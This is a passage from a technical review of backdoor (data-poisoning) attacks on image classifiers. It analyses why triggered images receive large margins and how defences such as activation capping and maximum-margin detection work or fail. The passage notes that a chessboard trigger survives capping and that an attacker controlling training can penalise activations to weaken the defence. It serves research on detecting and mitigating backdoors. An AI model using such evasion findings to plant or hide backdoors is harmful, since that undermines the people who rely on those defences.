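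Even when all these conditions hold, 2τ is the margin of the trigger alone. A triggered photograph also contains the source class's features, which count against the target class. Its guaranteed margin is τ, as assumed at the start of the derivation, and a clean training image has the same guarantee. The derivation therefore doesn't show that the network is more confident on triggered images than on clean ones.

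Nor is the figure of 2τ peculiar to triggers. Take any clean image x_a from class a and any clean image x_b from class b. Adding their two margin inequalities gives

(w_a − w_b) · (x_a − x_b) ≥ 2τ

In both linear and nonlinear networks, any change that turns one training image into another with a different label must shift the difference between the two logits by at least 2τ. In a linear network, the trigger shifts this difference by the same amount for every image, so the shift must be large enough for the image whose classification is hardest to change.

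That requirement can raise the average margin, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are two classes, and clean source images have margins from 4 to 12 with a mean of 7, so τ is 4. If the trigger adds a fixed amount C towards the target class, an image with a source margin of M ends up with a target margin of C − M. For the image with a source margin of 12 to reach a target margin of 4, C must be at least 16. When C is 16, the triggered images have target margins that also run from 4 to 12, but with a mean of 9.

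The higher mean depends entirely on the skew of the source margins:

| Source margins, all from 4 to 12 | Source mean | Smallest fixed contribution | Triggered mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly near the low end | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| Symmetric | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Mostly near the high end | 9 | 16 | 7 |

The triggered mean is higher only when the source mean lies below the midpoint of the range. Even then, the effect on confidence is tiny. With two classes, increasing the margin from 7 to 9 raises confidence from 0.9991 to 0.9999.

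An outlier could have a much larger effect. If one poisoned image had a source margin of 30 and the mean stayed near 7, C would have to be 34, and the average triggered margin would be about 27. But a deep network doesn't have to shift every image by the same amount. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the trigger's effect on the network's features as a vector that depends on the image. A network that shifted hard images further than easy ones could satisfy every inequality without any excess margin. Finding out whether real networks do this would take experiments.

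### Three classes in two dimensions

Wang and colleagues illustrated their argument with points in the plane, using three classes with 500 training points each. They drew each class from a mixture of many Gaussians to imitate the variability of natural classes. They then added either 10 or 100 backdoor points labeled as class 3 and trained a network with three hidden layers on each version of the dataset.

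Both networks classified nearly 91% of clean test points correctly. The attack success rate was 92% with 10 backdoor points and 99% with 100. When Wang and colleagues plotted each class's margin across the plane, class 3's largest margin was far above those of the other two classes. The difference was more obvious with 100 backdoor points.

This clearly shows that a few consistent points can distort a network's logits. However, a maximum margin is only indirect evidence about triggered points, and the experiment doesn't identify its cause. More repetition could lead to more overfitting, as Wang and colleagues propose, but a larger sample of source points is also more likely to include one with a large margin, which would require a larger contribution from the trigger.

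Poisoning also gives the target class more training examples than the others, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that severe class imbalance can produce a similar effect. To test this, they used a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set with 4,000 examples in every class. MM-BD still detected the attack (p = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷), so the abnormal margin does not depend on imbalance.

### Learning a trigger detector

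The linear derivation assumes that the classifier fits every poisoned sample. A linear classifier may not do so when there are few poisoned samples and the trigger is faint. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how much a nonlinear feature helps.

The data consist of two Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a share π of the source class, shifts those points by a distance α in the trigger's direction, and flips their labels. A linear model fitted by least squares responds only to the shift in the poisoned samples' mean. Its weights tilt towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered test point is also shifted by α in that direction, so the attack's success depends on πα².

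Seddik and Seddik then add a single quadratic term:

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

If u lines up with the trigger, the quadratic term acts as a trigger detector. Its contribution to the margin grows as α⁴, and the success of the attack depends on πα⁴. An attacker who uses a hundredth as many poisoned samples therefore needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong, compared with 10 times for the linear model. For both models, accuracy on clean data changes only by order π². Seddik and Seddik also trained networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing, and on CIFAR-10. At every poisoning rate, attacks on networks that learned their features needed a weaker trigger than attacks on networks with frozen features.

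This result supports a version of the shortcut explanation in which the network learns a feature specifically for the trigger. But Seddik and Seddik largely assume that the network learns this feature, because their exact results fix u in the direction that responds most to the trigger. When they trained u by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. Their theory also predicts success rates and provides little information about confidence. It uses squared error, which penalises outputs that overshoot the label, so it doesn't keep pushing margins larger as cross-entropy does.

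### The strongest feature in the data

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, turn the idea of a dominant trigger into a formal assumption. They define a feature as any yes-or-no function of an image, such as "contains cat ears" or "contains the trigger". A feature's support is the set of training examples that have it. Its output function g(k) is the average margin on examples with the feature, for networks whose training data include exactly k such examples. The margin here is that of the example's own label, which for a poisoned sample is the target class. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

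s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose there are p poisoned samples. The assumption is that for some share q between 0 and 1 and some δ > 0,

s_trigger(qp) ≥ δ + s_φ(qp)

for every other feature φ that also has a support of p examples. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger. They add that the margin on triggered images must be low without poisoned samples and high with all p of them, so it must rise quickly somewhere in between. But this doesn't guarantee a fast rise at qp, or that other features gain more slowly there.

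Even if the trigger is the strongest feature, in the sense that its margin grows fastest with each example, the network need not be unusually confident about it. Far more examples contribute to the margins on clean images, so those margins can still end up larger.

To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same label. They trained 100,000 networks on random halves of this dataset. For each image they tested, they averaged the margin over the networks that had not trained on it. The margin on poisoned images rose steadily with the number of other poisoned images in the training half, while the margin on clean images did not change. This is direct evidence that a network's response to the trigger grows as the trigger is repeated in training, and that it carries over to images the network has not seen.

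They then tested eight attacks, four dirty-label and four clean-label, with poisoning rates of 1.5% to 10%. For each training image, they estimated how much an extra poisoned sample would raise its margin. In seven of the attacks, a randomly chosen poisoned image had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time. In the other, a dirty-label attack with 5% poisoning, the figure was 61%.

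This exception occurred because the margin had stopped growing. Networks trained on half of that dataset had already seen about 1,235 poisoned samples, and a few more made no visible difference. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random 30% subsets instead, the strength rose and the figure increased to 99%. The network classified only 13% of triggered test images correctly in this attack, so a highly effective trigger can have almost no strength at the point where it is measured. The result also suggests that repetition does not keep raising the margin at the same rate, but the plotted range covers only about 15 poisoned samples, so a slow rise could have escaped notice.

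These comparisons show that extra poisoned samples help other poisoned images more than clean ones, but they don't compare the trigger with other features, as the assumption does. The detector that Khaddaj and colleagues built is a better test because it searches for the strongest feature without using any knowledge of the trigger. It looks for groups of training examples whose presence most improves the network's margins on the rest of the group. Its scores ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one 74% to 96% of the time. After the researchers removed the highest-scoring images and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was at least 83% in all eight cases. The assumption therefore seems to be a good approximation for these attacks, although the search is approximate and may have missed a stronger feature.

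A feature can be strong in this sense without outweighing everything else in an image. In one of the clean-label attacks, the network still classified 76% of triggered images correctly, compared with 87% of clean ones, yet the strength estimates separated poisoned from clean training images almost perfectly. Khaddaj and colleagues measure strength on the poisoned training images, which in a clean-label attack already belong to the target class. The trigger can raise the margin on those images even if it can't outweigh the features of another class.

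### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj and colleagues also argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. In one demonstration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to pictures from other classes then pushed the network's predictions towards "cat". In another, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else made an ImageNet classifier trained on unmodified data predict "tennis ball". They cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

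If the shortcut explanation is right, natural features that vary as little as a trigger should affect the logits in a similar way. Wang and colleagues agree, noting that a very consistent feature shared by the images of a class creates an "intrinsic" backdoor that is hard to tell apart from a planted one. On this view, the response to a trigger is an extreme case of how networks respond to any consistent cue. A dirty-label attack adds a conflict with the source class, which forces the network to rank the cue above normally reliable features.

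### How one easy feature suppresses others

Research on networks without backdoors helps explain why a network would rely on the trigger. Simplicity bias is the tendency to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, even when more complex features predict it equally well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports tests of several architectures on data in which every feature fully predicted the label. Randomising the simplest feature reduced the networks' ability to separate the classes to chance (an area under the curve of about 0.5), while randomising all the complex features left the area at a perfect 1.00.

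These tests used synthetic or partly synthetic data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had no general definition of a feature, so they chose datasets in which the features were easy to define. Morwani and colleagues give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than the image classifiers in most backdoor experiments.

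In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a two-layer branch to a deeper CIFAR-10 classifier, connecting the input directly to the final layer. They trained both branches together by averaging their outputs. Early in training, under five attacks, the shallow branch had a higher attack success rate than the deep one but lower accuracy on clean images, as expected for such a small branch. The higher success rate shows that recognising these triggers takes very little computation. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the branches' confidence.

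Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for the bias. The gradient of an example's cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits shrinks as the network becomes confident in the example's label. With two classes, the label's probability starts at about 0.5. Once an easy feature alone has raised it to 0.999, this gradient is 500 times smaller, and the example does little to strengthen any other feature.

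Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, who coined the term, demonstrated the effect by brightening every picture of a dog and darkening every picture of a cat. A network trained on these pictures classified all the modified test images correctly, but only 43.2% of the unmodified ones, which is worse than guessing. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, later gave a formal definition. If s_i is the strength of feature i in the data and z_j* is the trained network's response to feature j, then feature i starves feature j when

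dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

Making one feature stronger weakens the network's response to another. This has been proved for two coupled features of unequal strength in a two-class problem, for very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their weights.

Unlike the brightness cue, a trigger appears in only a small share of the training images. Clean images continue to strengthen the natural features, so clean accuracy survives. In a dirty-label poisoned sample, the natural features indicate a different label from the assigned one, so the network cannot rely on them to predict the assigned label. The main alternative to learning the trigger is to memorise each relabelled image separately, and the trigger would starve that alternative of gradient. Gradient starvation can therefore help explain why the network learns the trigger, but the trigger overrides the frog because the clean and poisoned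 labels conflict.

For clean-label attacks, gradient starvation may even work against the trigger. Tachet des Combes and colleagues considered a class in which every image has one feature and a share λ of the images also has a second. In their simplified network, the response to the rarer feature is at most λ times the response to the common one. If training stops when the common feature alone gives a confidence of 0.9999, an input with only the rarer feature gets a confidence of at most 0.72 when 10% of the class has that feature, and at most 0.52 when 1% does. A trigger added to a tenth of the correctly labelled birds is the rarer feature, since every bird already has features that predict the label. The theorem treats the two features as equally large, so a more conspicuous trigger could do better. The result is still consistent with Turner and colleagues' finding that a patch on unmodified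 target-class images rarely worked well.

Pezeshki and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that a network can be overconfident in a shortcut it has learned, which none of the above shows. They trained networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using images whose colour matched the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other. In the test set, colour matched the label only 10% of the time. When they removed the digits and showed an ordinary network the colours alone, it was right 9.4% of the time, yet the entropy of its predicted probabilities was 0.00, meaning it was almost certain of its answers. This was overconfident even for the training data, where colour predicted the label with 85% accuracy, assuming the two parts were equally large. A network calibrated to that rate would have an entropy of about 0.42 nats.

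Pezeshki and colleagues then trained a network with a penalty on the squares of its logits, designed to prevent starvation. When shown only the colours, it made the same choices as the ordinary network, with the same 9.4% accuracy, but its entropy was 0.41. When the digits were visible too, its accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 23.9% for the ordinary network. Both networks had learned the shortcut, but only the ordinary one was nearly certain, so relying on a shortcut doesn't have to produce extreme confidence. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference in confidence was due to reduced starvation, because a penalty on large logits also lowers confidence directly.

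## How does training inflate logits and activations?

The two networks that Pezeshki and colleagues trained both relied on colour as a shortcut, but only the one without a penalty on its logits was nearly certain of its predictions. Confidence depends on how large the logits grow, and cross-entropy keeps pushing the label's logit further above the others. Even when a network gives "bird" a probability of 0.999 for a poisoned frog image with that label, the gradient of the loss is still −0.001 for the "bird" logit and totals 0.001 for the others.

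### Growth with training time

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where this push leads for a linear classifier that can fit every training label. Once such a classifier gets everything right, doubling its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights is best. With two classes and plain gradient descent, the weights after t steps are

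w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The examples closest to the boundary have a margin of exactly 1 under ŵ, so their margins grow like ln t. The loss falls like 1/t. Growth is therefore endless but very slow: ln t is 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million.

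The theorem applies equally to clean and poisoned examples. Suppose the training set contains a clean image of a frog and a copy with a faint trigger, labelled "bird". The boundary has to pass between them, so their distances from it add up to at most the length of the trigger. Both are therefore likely to be among the examples closest to the boundary, whose margins grow most slowly. After long training in a linear network, many ordinary images would then have larger margins than the poisoned ones.

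### A model with one feature

A simpler calculation shows how repetition affects the margin. Suppose n training examples share a single feature of strength s, and a two-class classifier has one weight w for it, so that the margin is γ = sw. Once the classifier is fairly confident, the cross-entropy of each example is close to e^(−γ), and each example pushes w upwards at a rate of s·e^(−γ). With a learning rate η, the margin grows at the rate

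dγ/dt = k e^(−γ), with k = ηns²

The strength enters twice because a stronger feature produces a larger push on the weight and also turns each change in the weight into a larger change in the margin. Rearranging gives e^γ dγ = k dt, and integrating from a margin of zero gives

γ = ln(1 + kt)

| kt | Margin γ | Confidence with two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.917 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.9990 |
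| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.9999 |

Late in training, a tenfold increase in k adds about 2.3 to the margin, whether it comes from ten times as many examples or from a feature 3.2 times as strong. By then, confidence is nearly saturated, so the larger margin raises it only slightly. Approximating the loss has little effect on the margin, which at kt = 1,000 is 6.91 with the approximation and 6.90 with the exact logistic loss.

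Repetition alone doesn't give the trigger an advantage over a feature that every clean image of a class shares. Wang and colleagues, who developed MM-BD, used 500 poisoned images in their BadNets attacks on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary class has 5,000 clean images. A feature as strong as the trigger and present in all 5,000 would end up 2.3 ahead of it. But if natural features vary as much as Wang and colleagues argue, few appear in every image. The trigger would end up 0.7 ahead of an equally strong feature found in only 250 images. However, a clean image usually has several such features, and their contributions add up.

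In a dirty-label attack, the trigger conflicts with the image's own features and has to outweigh them. Suppose a frog's features give "frog" a fixed lead of M over "bird", the poisoned label. The poisoned sample then starts with a margin of −M, and its later margin is still about ln(kt), so the trigger contributes M + ln(kt). With M = 7 and kt = 1,000, the trigger contributes 13.9, but the triggered frog's margin is only 6.9. As in the 2τ derivation, the conflict increases the trigger's effect without making the network more confident about the triggered image.

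Real training differs from this model in several ways. Features compete for gradient, and in a deep network they change along with the weights applied to them, so k isn't constant. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, stops the margin from growing indefinitely. In the one-feature model with a penalty of (λ/2)w², the margin settles where γe^γ = ns²/λ. If the right side is 1,000, the margin is 5.2, and ten times as many examples raise it to 7.2, an increase of 2.0 instead of the 2.3 expected without weight decay. Wang and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, and Soudry and colleagues note that Adam changes which solution training approaches. The model also describes only training examples, so applying it to new images assumes that the response carries over.

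Some evidence suggests that longer training strengthens a backdoor. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, trained residual networks on data with 2% poisoning and added a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the pixels. With the strongest of three penalties, the attack success rate was 6.6% after 90 epochs and 70.7% after 450. With the weakest, it rose from 82.1% to 88.2%. In the one-feature model, training five times as long adds 1.6 to the margin, which could flip the predictions for many images if the target class was only slightly behind. But these are success rates under an unusual penalty, and clean accuracy also rose, so they are weak evidence about confidence in ordinary backdoored networks.

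The choice of loss matters as well. Granziol also analyses a kernel model trained with squared error, in which n nearly identical poisoned samples change the output on a triggered input by

qyn / (c + n)

where y is the attacker's label as a number, q is the similarity between the triggered input and the poisoned samples (at most 1), and c depends on the regularisation. The effect grows in proportion to n at first, then levels off at qy. Repetition can bring the output up to the label but not beyond it, whereas cross-entropy has no such target.

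### A higher target logit and lower rivals

Wang and colleagues claim that a repeated trigger raises the target logit and lowers the others. To support this, they compared a clean CIFAR-10 network with one backdoored to classify images as "deer" when a single pixel was brightened. In each network, they used gradient ascent to find an input that maximised the "deer" logit, without also minimising the other nine. Those nine were still much lower in the backdoored network than in the clean one.

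Training suppresses rival logits to some extent in any classifier. The entries of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits add up to zero, as they do for the poisoned frog above, so each step of plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the last layer's weight vectors unchanged. If that sum starts near zero, the logits for any input add up to roughly zero. In a ten-class network, a target logit that exceeds nine equal rival logits by 10 is then about 9, and each rival logit is about −1. Adam doesn't preserve the sum exactly because it rescales each weight's step separately.

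The result is notable mainly for the contrast with the clean network. That contrast comes from one backdoored network and one clean network, tested on inputs found by optimisation, not photographs carrying the trigger. Confidence depends only on the combined effect on the margin.

Another experiment in the same appendix suggests why a trigger might suppress the logits of other classes so effectively. When Wang and colleagues maximised the logit for "plunger" in a clean Tiny ImageNet network, the logit for "drumstick" became similarly large, possibly because the objects look alike. Similar natural classes share features, so evidence for one can raise the logit of another. A trigger that appears only with the target label is not shared with other classes, so it may not raise their logits in this way.

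Even a strong response to the trigger may not make the target class stand out. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) shows this with a linear model. It treats the target class's weights as the sum of a natural part, which is a combination of the class's clean training examples, and a part that comes from the trigger, and considers only the component of the trigger part at right angles to the natural part. For inputs of length 1, the largest possible logit is the length of the weight vector. If the natural part has length 10 and the trigger part has length 3, the largest logit is √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4. A clean class with unusually distinctive features could easily match that. If the search for the largest logit is limited to directions at right angles to each class's own clean examples, the target class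 still reaches 3 and every other class drops to zero.

Their model includes boosting but not suppression, because it builds each clean class's weights only from that class's examples. Cross-entropy training also subtracts poisoned frog examples from the weights for "frog", which is one way a trigger can lower the source logit.

### Activations on triggered images

If large logits come from large signals inside the network, triggered images should produce unusually large activations. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) measured activations in the final convolutional layer with and without the trigger, using the sum of their absolute values, the length of the activation vector, and the largest single absolute value. The trigger raised the highest recorded value of all three measures, with the biggest increase in the largest single value. This suggests that a few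 neurons responded especially strongly, although a maximum over many images may not reflect the typical image.

*Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to MM-BD, plots the largest activation in each feature map for clean and triggered images. A BadNets patch raised many of these maxima far above their clean values. A "chessboard" trigger, which brightens every other pixel by 3/255, raised them only slightly. In a BadNets network trained with LeakyReLU, an activation function that lets negative values through, the trigger produced extreme positive and negative values in the first convolutional layer.

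The effect on length can be quite small by the last hidden layer. Granziol measured that layer's features in a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1% poisoning and an L-shaped trigger. The table shows averages over the nine non-target classes. The spread is the length of the vector of the features' standard deviations, and the typical length is the square root of the sum of the squared mean length and the squared spread.

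| Images | Length of the mean vector | Spread | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, target class | 5.2 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Clean, other classes | 5.3 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Triggered, other classes | 5.9 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Triggered, target class | 6.7 | 0.9 | 6.8 |

For the nine other classes, the trigger lengthened the typical vector by only about 5%, and in a few classes not at all. The mean vector grew by more, 11%, because triggered images cluster much more tightly than clean ones, and a mean vector is longer when the individual vectors point in similar directions. The largest increase was for target-class images that also carried the trigger. That makes sense if natural and trigger features add up when both favour the target class, but partly oppose each other on a triggered image from another class, such as a frog.

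The tight clustering may matter more for confidence than the extra length. Triggered images from other classes were, on average, closer to the clean target mean than genuine target-class images were, at a distance of about 1.8 compared with 2.2. With such features, fewer triggered images would be hard to classify. This could produce a small gap in average confidence, like the three points that DTInspector reports for BadNets, even without unusually large margins on typical images.

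Clustering could also partly explain why predictions on triggered images are stable. In Granziol's kernel model with exponential weights, the squared gradient of the output at a triggered input is (r²/ℓ⁴)(Δf)², where r is the distance to the poisoned cluster, ℓ is the width of the kernel and Δf is the trigger's effect on the output. As r shrinks, the output becomes flat around the triggered input while the trigger's effect remains large. Predictions would then be stable because small changes to the input barely change the output, whatever the margin.

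Granziol connects the clustering to neural collapse, the tendency of last-layer features to gather around their class means once a network fits nearly all its training data. But *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) found that every backdoored network it tested was less collapsed than clean ones on at least one measure. Both findings could be true, because triggered images can form their own tight cluster at some distance from the mean of the target class's clean images, and a class with two clusters is less collapsed than a class with one.

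### Capping the activations

Larger activations on triggered images could be a side effect of the backdoor. To find out whether the backdoor depends on them, one can limit them and see whether it still works. Wang and colleagues did this with MM-BM, a repair method that leaves all the weights alone and gives each convolutional filter a ceiling, so that an activation a becomes min(a, z). Using a few clean images, it searches for the lowest ceilings that keep the logits on those images close to their original values and accuracy at 95% or more. In the CIFAR-10 networks, Wang and colleagues capped only the first, fifth and ninth convolutional layers. These are the average attack success rates for attacks that used all nine non-target classes as sources:

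| Trigger | Before capping | Caps from 20 clean images per class | Caps from 500 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.9% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Single-colour patch | 98.4% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Blended patch | 96.9% | 9.9% | 2.3% |
| One brightened pixel | 91.3% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Chessboard | 99.9% | 99.5% | 53.1% |

With 20 images per class, accuracy on clean images fell by at most about three percentage points. The blended trigger was a 3 × 3 patch mixed in at 20% strength, so the result doesn't cover faint overlays across the whole image.

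Most of the repaired networks stopped predicting the target class and also recovered the true class. In the 2023 follow-up, Wang and colleagues applied the same method with 50 clean images per class, and the capped networks assigned 87% of BadNets images to their true class. The evidence for the true class was therefore still in the network, and it determined the prediction once the response to the trigger had shrunk.

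In the follow-up, MM-BM also reduced the success rates of other kinds of attack, from 96.3% to 9.9% for WaNet's warping trigger and from 94.1% to 1.8% for a clean-label attack. The clean-label attack used a visible 3 × 3 patch, as BadNets did, so its result may be due more to the patch than to the labels.

Results on other datasets were less uniform. Caps lowered the success rate of BadNets attacks to below 2% on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but on traffic signs the single-pixel trigger still worked 26.8% of the time and the chessboard trigger 78.2%.

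### Why the chessboard survives

Wang and colleagues suggest that the chessboard trigger works by changing many neurons slightly. Suppose one trigger raises a single activation by 10, and another raises a hundred activations by 0.1 each. If all the weights to the target logit equal 1, both triggers raise that logit by 10, but the vector of activation changes has length 10 for the first trigger and 1 for the second. Capping each activation at 0.2 above its clean level would remove 98% of the first trigger's effect and none of the second's.

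They attribute this spread partly to how little the chessboard changes each pixel. The total size of the change can't be the reason, because the two triggers are similar in size. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the chessboard has a Euclidean length of 0.46 over a CIFAR-10 image if no pixel reaches the maximum. The single-pixel trigger, which adds 75/255 in each colour channel, has a length of 0.51. Caps disabled the single-pixel backdoor but hardly affected the chessboard one, so their effect probably depends on how the change is distributed across the image.

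A calculation along the lines of *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023) makes the comparison more precise. Let D(x) be the target logit minus the source logit. For a small trigger δ, D changes by approximately ∇D · δ, which is at most ‖∇D‖‖δ‖. To cancel a source lead of M, the trigger therefore needs

‖∇D‖ ≥ M / ‖δ‖

With M = 7, the gradient must have a length of at least about 15 for the chessboard and 14 for the single pixel, so the logits must respond steeply to both triggers. Capping can reduce this steepness because a neuron at its cap no longer responds to small changes. It doesn't affect neurons that stay below their caps, as most of those carrying the chessboard signal presumably do.

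In the 2023 follow-up, Wang and colleagues instead chose the caps by directly limiting the largest margin each class could reach on any input. With 50 clean images per class, the chessboard attack's average success rate fell to 26%, compared with 82% under the original method. The standard deviation was 36 points, so the new caps worked on some networks and failed on others. In a separate test, the same caps cut the success rate of an all-to-all chessboard attack, which sends each class to the next one, from 90% to 2%, so the pattern itself doesn't determine whether capping works.

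Many backdoors work through large activations, but the chessboard backdoor can produce abnormal logits without them. MM-BD, which looks for a class with an unusually large maximum margin, found the target class in 90% of the CIFAR-10 networks with a multi-source chessboard backdoor, even though their activations on triggered images were close to normal.

### What capping can establish

The capping experiments are weaker evidence about overconfidence than about the backdoor itself, because they report which class the network predicts, not how confident it is. When the attack success rate falls to 2%, almost no target-class predictions remain whose confidence could be measured. A more direct test would lower the caps gradually and check whether confidence on triggered images drops while the network still predicts the target class.

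The follow-up paper tests a detector that measures how much the margin of the originally predicted class shrinks when activations are capped. The drop clearly separated triggered test images from clean ones for BadNets and the clean-label attack, but the two distributions overlapped for the other attacks. So on patch-triggered photographs, much of the margin depends on activations that aren't needed to classify clean images.

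That might mean only that the trigger uses neurons that clean images leave idle, since the search lowers every ceiling that clean images don't need. Fine-pruning, a defence that removes such idle neurons, left BadNets with an average success rate of 86% in the same experiments, but reduced WaNet's to 0.4%. BadNets' patch must therefore work largely through neurons that clean images also use, by driving them beyond their normal range. WaNet's warp seems to depend more on idle neurons, so its response to capping is less clearly due to large activations.

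A backdoor can work without large activations, even when its trigger is a patch. Wang and colleagues gave an attacker full control of training and added a penalty on triggered activations above the margin-limiting caps. With a weak penalty, capping still reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%, and the network classified 90% of clean images correctly before capping. With a penalty twenty times stronger, the attack success rate after capping was 53%, but clean accuracy before capping fell to 78%.

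## Is the trigger learned first, and does that cause the overconfidence?

If margins keep growing throughout training, a feature that the network learns in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) has the most time to develop a large margin. According to the third explanation, the network learns the trigger this early, and the remaining epochs make it extremely confident when the trigger is present. Loss curves can show whether the network learns the trigger early, but not whether learning it early causes the overconfidence.

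### How fast the loss falls

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues measured how quickly networks fit poisoned images. For each of nine attacks, they poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a small residual network on the resulting dataset. In every case, the average cross-entropy loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs. For six attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs, while the loss on clean images declined steadily.

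| Attack | Attack success rate | Poisoned loss almost zero after two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, TrojanNN, Blend, Dynamic | 100% | Yes |
| Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack | 99.8% | Yes |
| DFST | 99.8% | Yes |
| Barni and colleagues' stripes | 99.5% | No |
| LBA | 99.1% | No |
| FC | 88.5% | No |

The Dynamic attack generates a different trigger for each image. DFST, LBA and FC target the network's internal features instead of adding a simple pattern to the pixels.

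Li and colleagues conclude that networks learn stronger attacks faster. The three slowest attacks had the three lowest success rates, but eight of the nine rates are within one percentage point of each other, so the pattern depends heavily on FC. Success rate and loss are also related, since a network that fits the poisoned samples poorly will usually fail on more triggered test images.

A cleaner comparison varies the poisoning rate within a single attack. When BadNets poisoned 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set, the loss on poisoned samples fell faster at higher rates, partly because the network sees ten times as many triggered images per epoch at 10% as at 1%. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, repeated the measurement on CIFAR-10 with a different residual network. In most cases the loss again fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, and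 both higher poisoning rates and stronger triggers made it fall faster.

But an average can hide many easy clean images. At the end of epoch 20, Li and colleagues took the 1% of training images with the lowest loss in networks trained on BadNets data. Poisoned samples made up 26% of this group on CIFAR-10, 21% on a subset of ImageNet and 89% on traffic signs, compared with the 10% expected in a random selection. On CIFAR-10, the group contained about 130 poisoned samples and 370 clean images. A poisoned sample was about three times as likely as a clean image to be in the group, but most of the images that the network fitted best were clean. The average poisoned loss had come close to zero 18 epochs earlier.

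This seems to conflict with DTInspector, which relies on poisoned samples being among the target-class images that the network classifies most confidently. But DTInspector ranks images within one class, whereas here the poisoned samples are compared with the easiest images from all ten classes. The traffic-sign network may differ because Li and colleagues trained it with a learning rate a tenth as large, which would have given clean images less chance to catch up.

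### Learning speed without time

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, use "learning speed" in a different sense. They give the poisoned samples a weight β in the training objective and increase it from 0 to 1:

L(clean data) + β L(poisoned samples) + λ‖w‖²

For each β, they find the best weights w and measure the loss on triggered test images. If the loss falls steeply at small values of β, the classifier needs little encouragement to learn the trigger. They summarise the curve by its initial slope, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

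slope = −(2/π) arctan(∂L_test/∂β), evaluated at β = 0

The derivative comes from influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the weight of a training example changes the loss on a test example:

∂L_test/∂β = −∇L_test · H⁻¹ ∇L_poison

Both gradients are with respect to the classifier's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. Poisoned samples have a large effect when their gradient points the same way as the gradient of the triggered test images and the objective is nearly flat in that direction. Regularisation reduces the effect because it adds curvature in every direction.

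Cinà and colleagues tested linear and kernel classifiers on pairs of classes, such as airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. They used poisoning rates of 1%, 10% and 20%. They also widened the patches on CIFAR-10 from 8 to 16 pixels and made a full-image pattern on larger photographs more visible. More poisoned samples, larger or more visible triggers and weaker regularisation all made the curves steeper. With strong regularisation, some classifiers stayed accurate on clean images while barely learning the trigger.

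These results matter for the early-learning explanation because they don't depend on the trigger being learned first. For the linear classifiers, the regularised objective has a single best solution, and successful training reaches it regardless of what is learned first. Larger triggers and more poisoned samples increase the trigger's effect on that solution, and the same two factors speed up learning in deep networks.

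The slope is less informative for deep networks. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 for ten epochs with poisoning rates of 5% and 15%. The estimated slope was 0.9955 in both cases, but the success rates were 42% and 88%. The arctangent maps all large derivatives to values just below 1. Inverting it for their four ResNet-18 results shows that the poisoned samples need little weight. At β = 0.1, the loss on triggered images had already fallen by between two thirds and nearly all of its drop at β = 1.

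### A theory of what the network learns first

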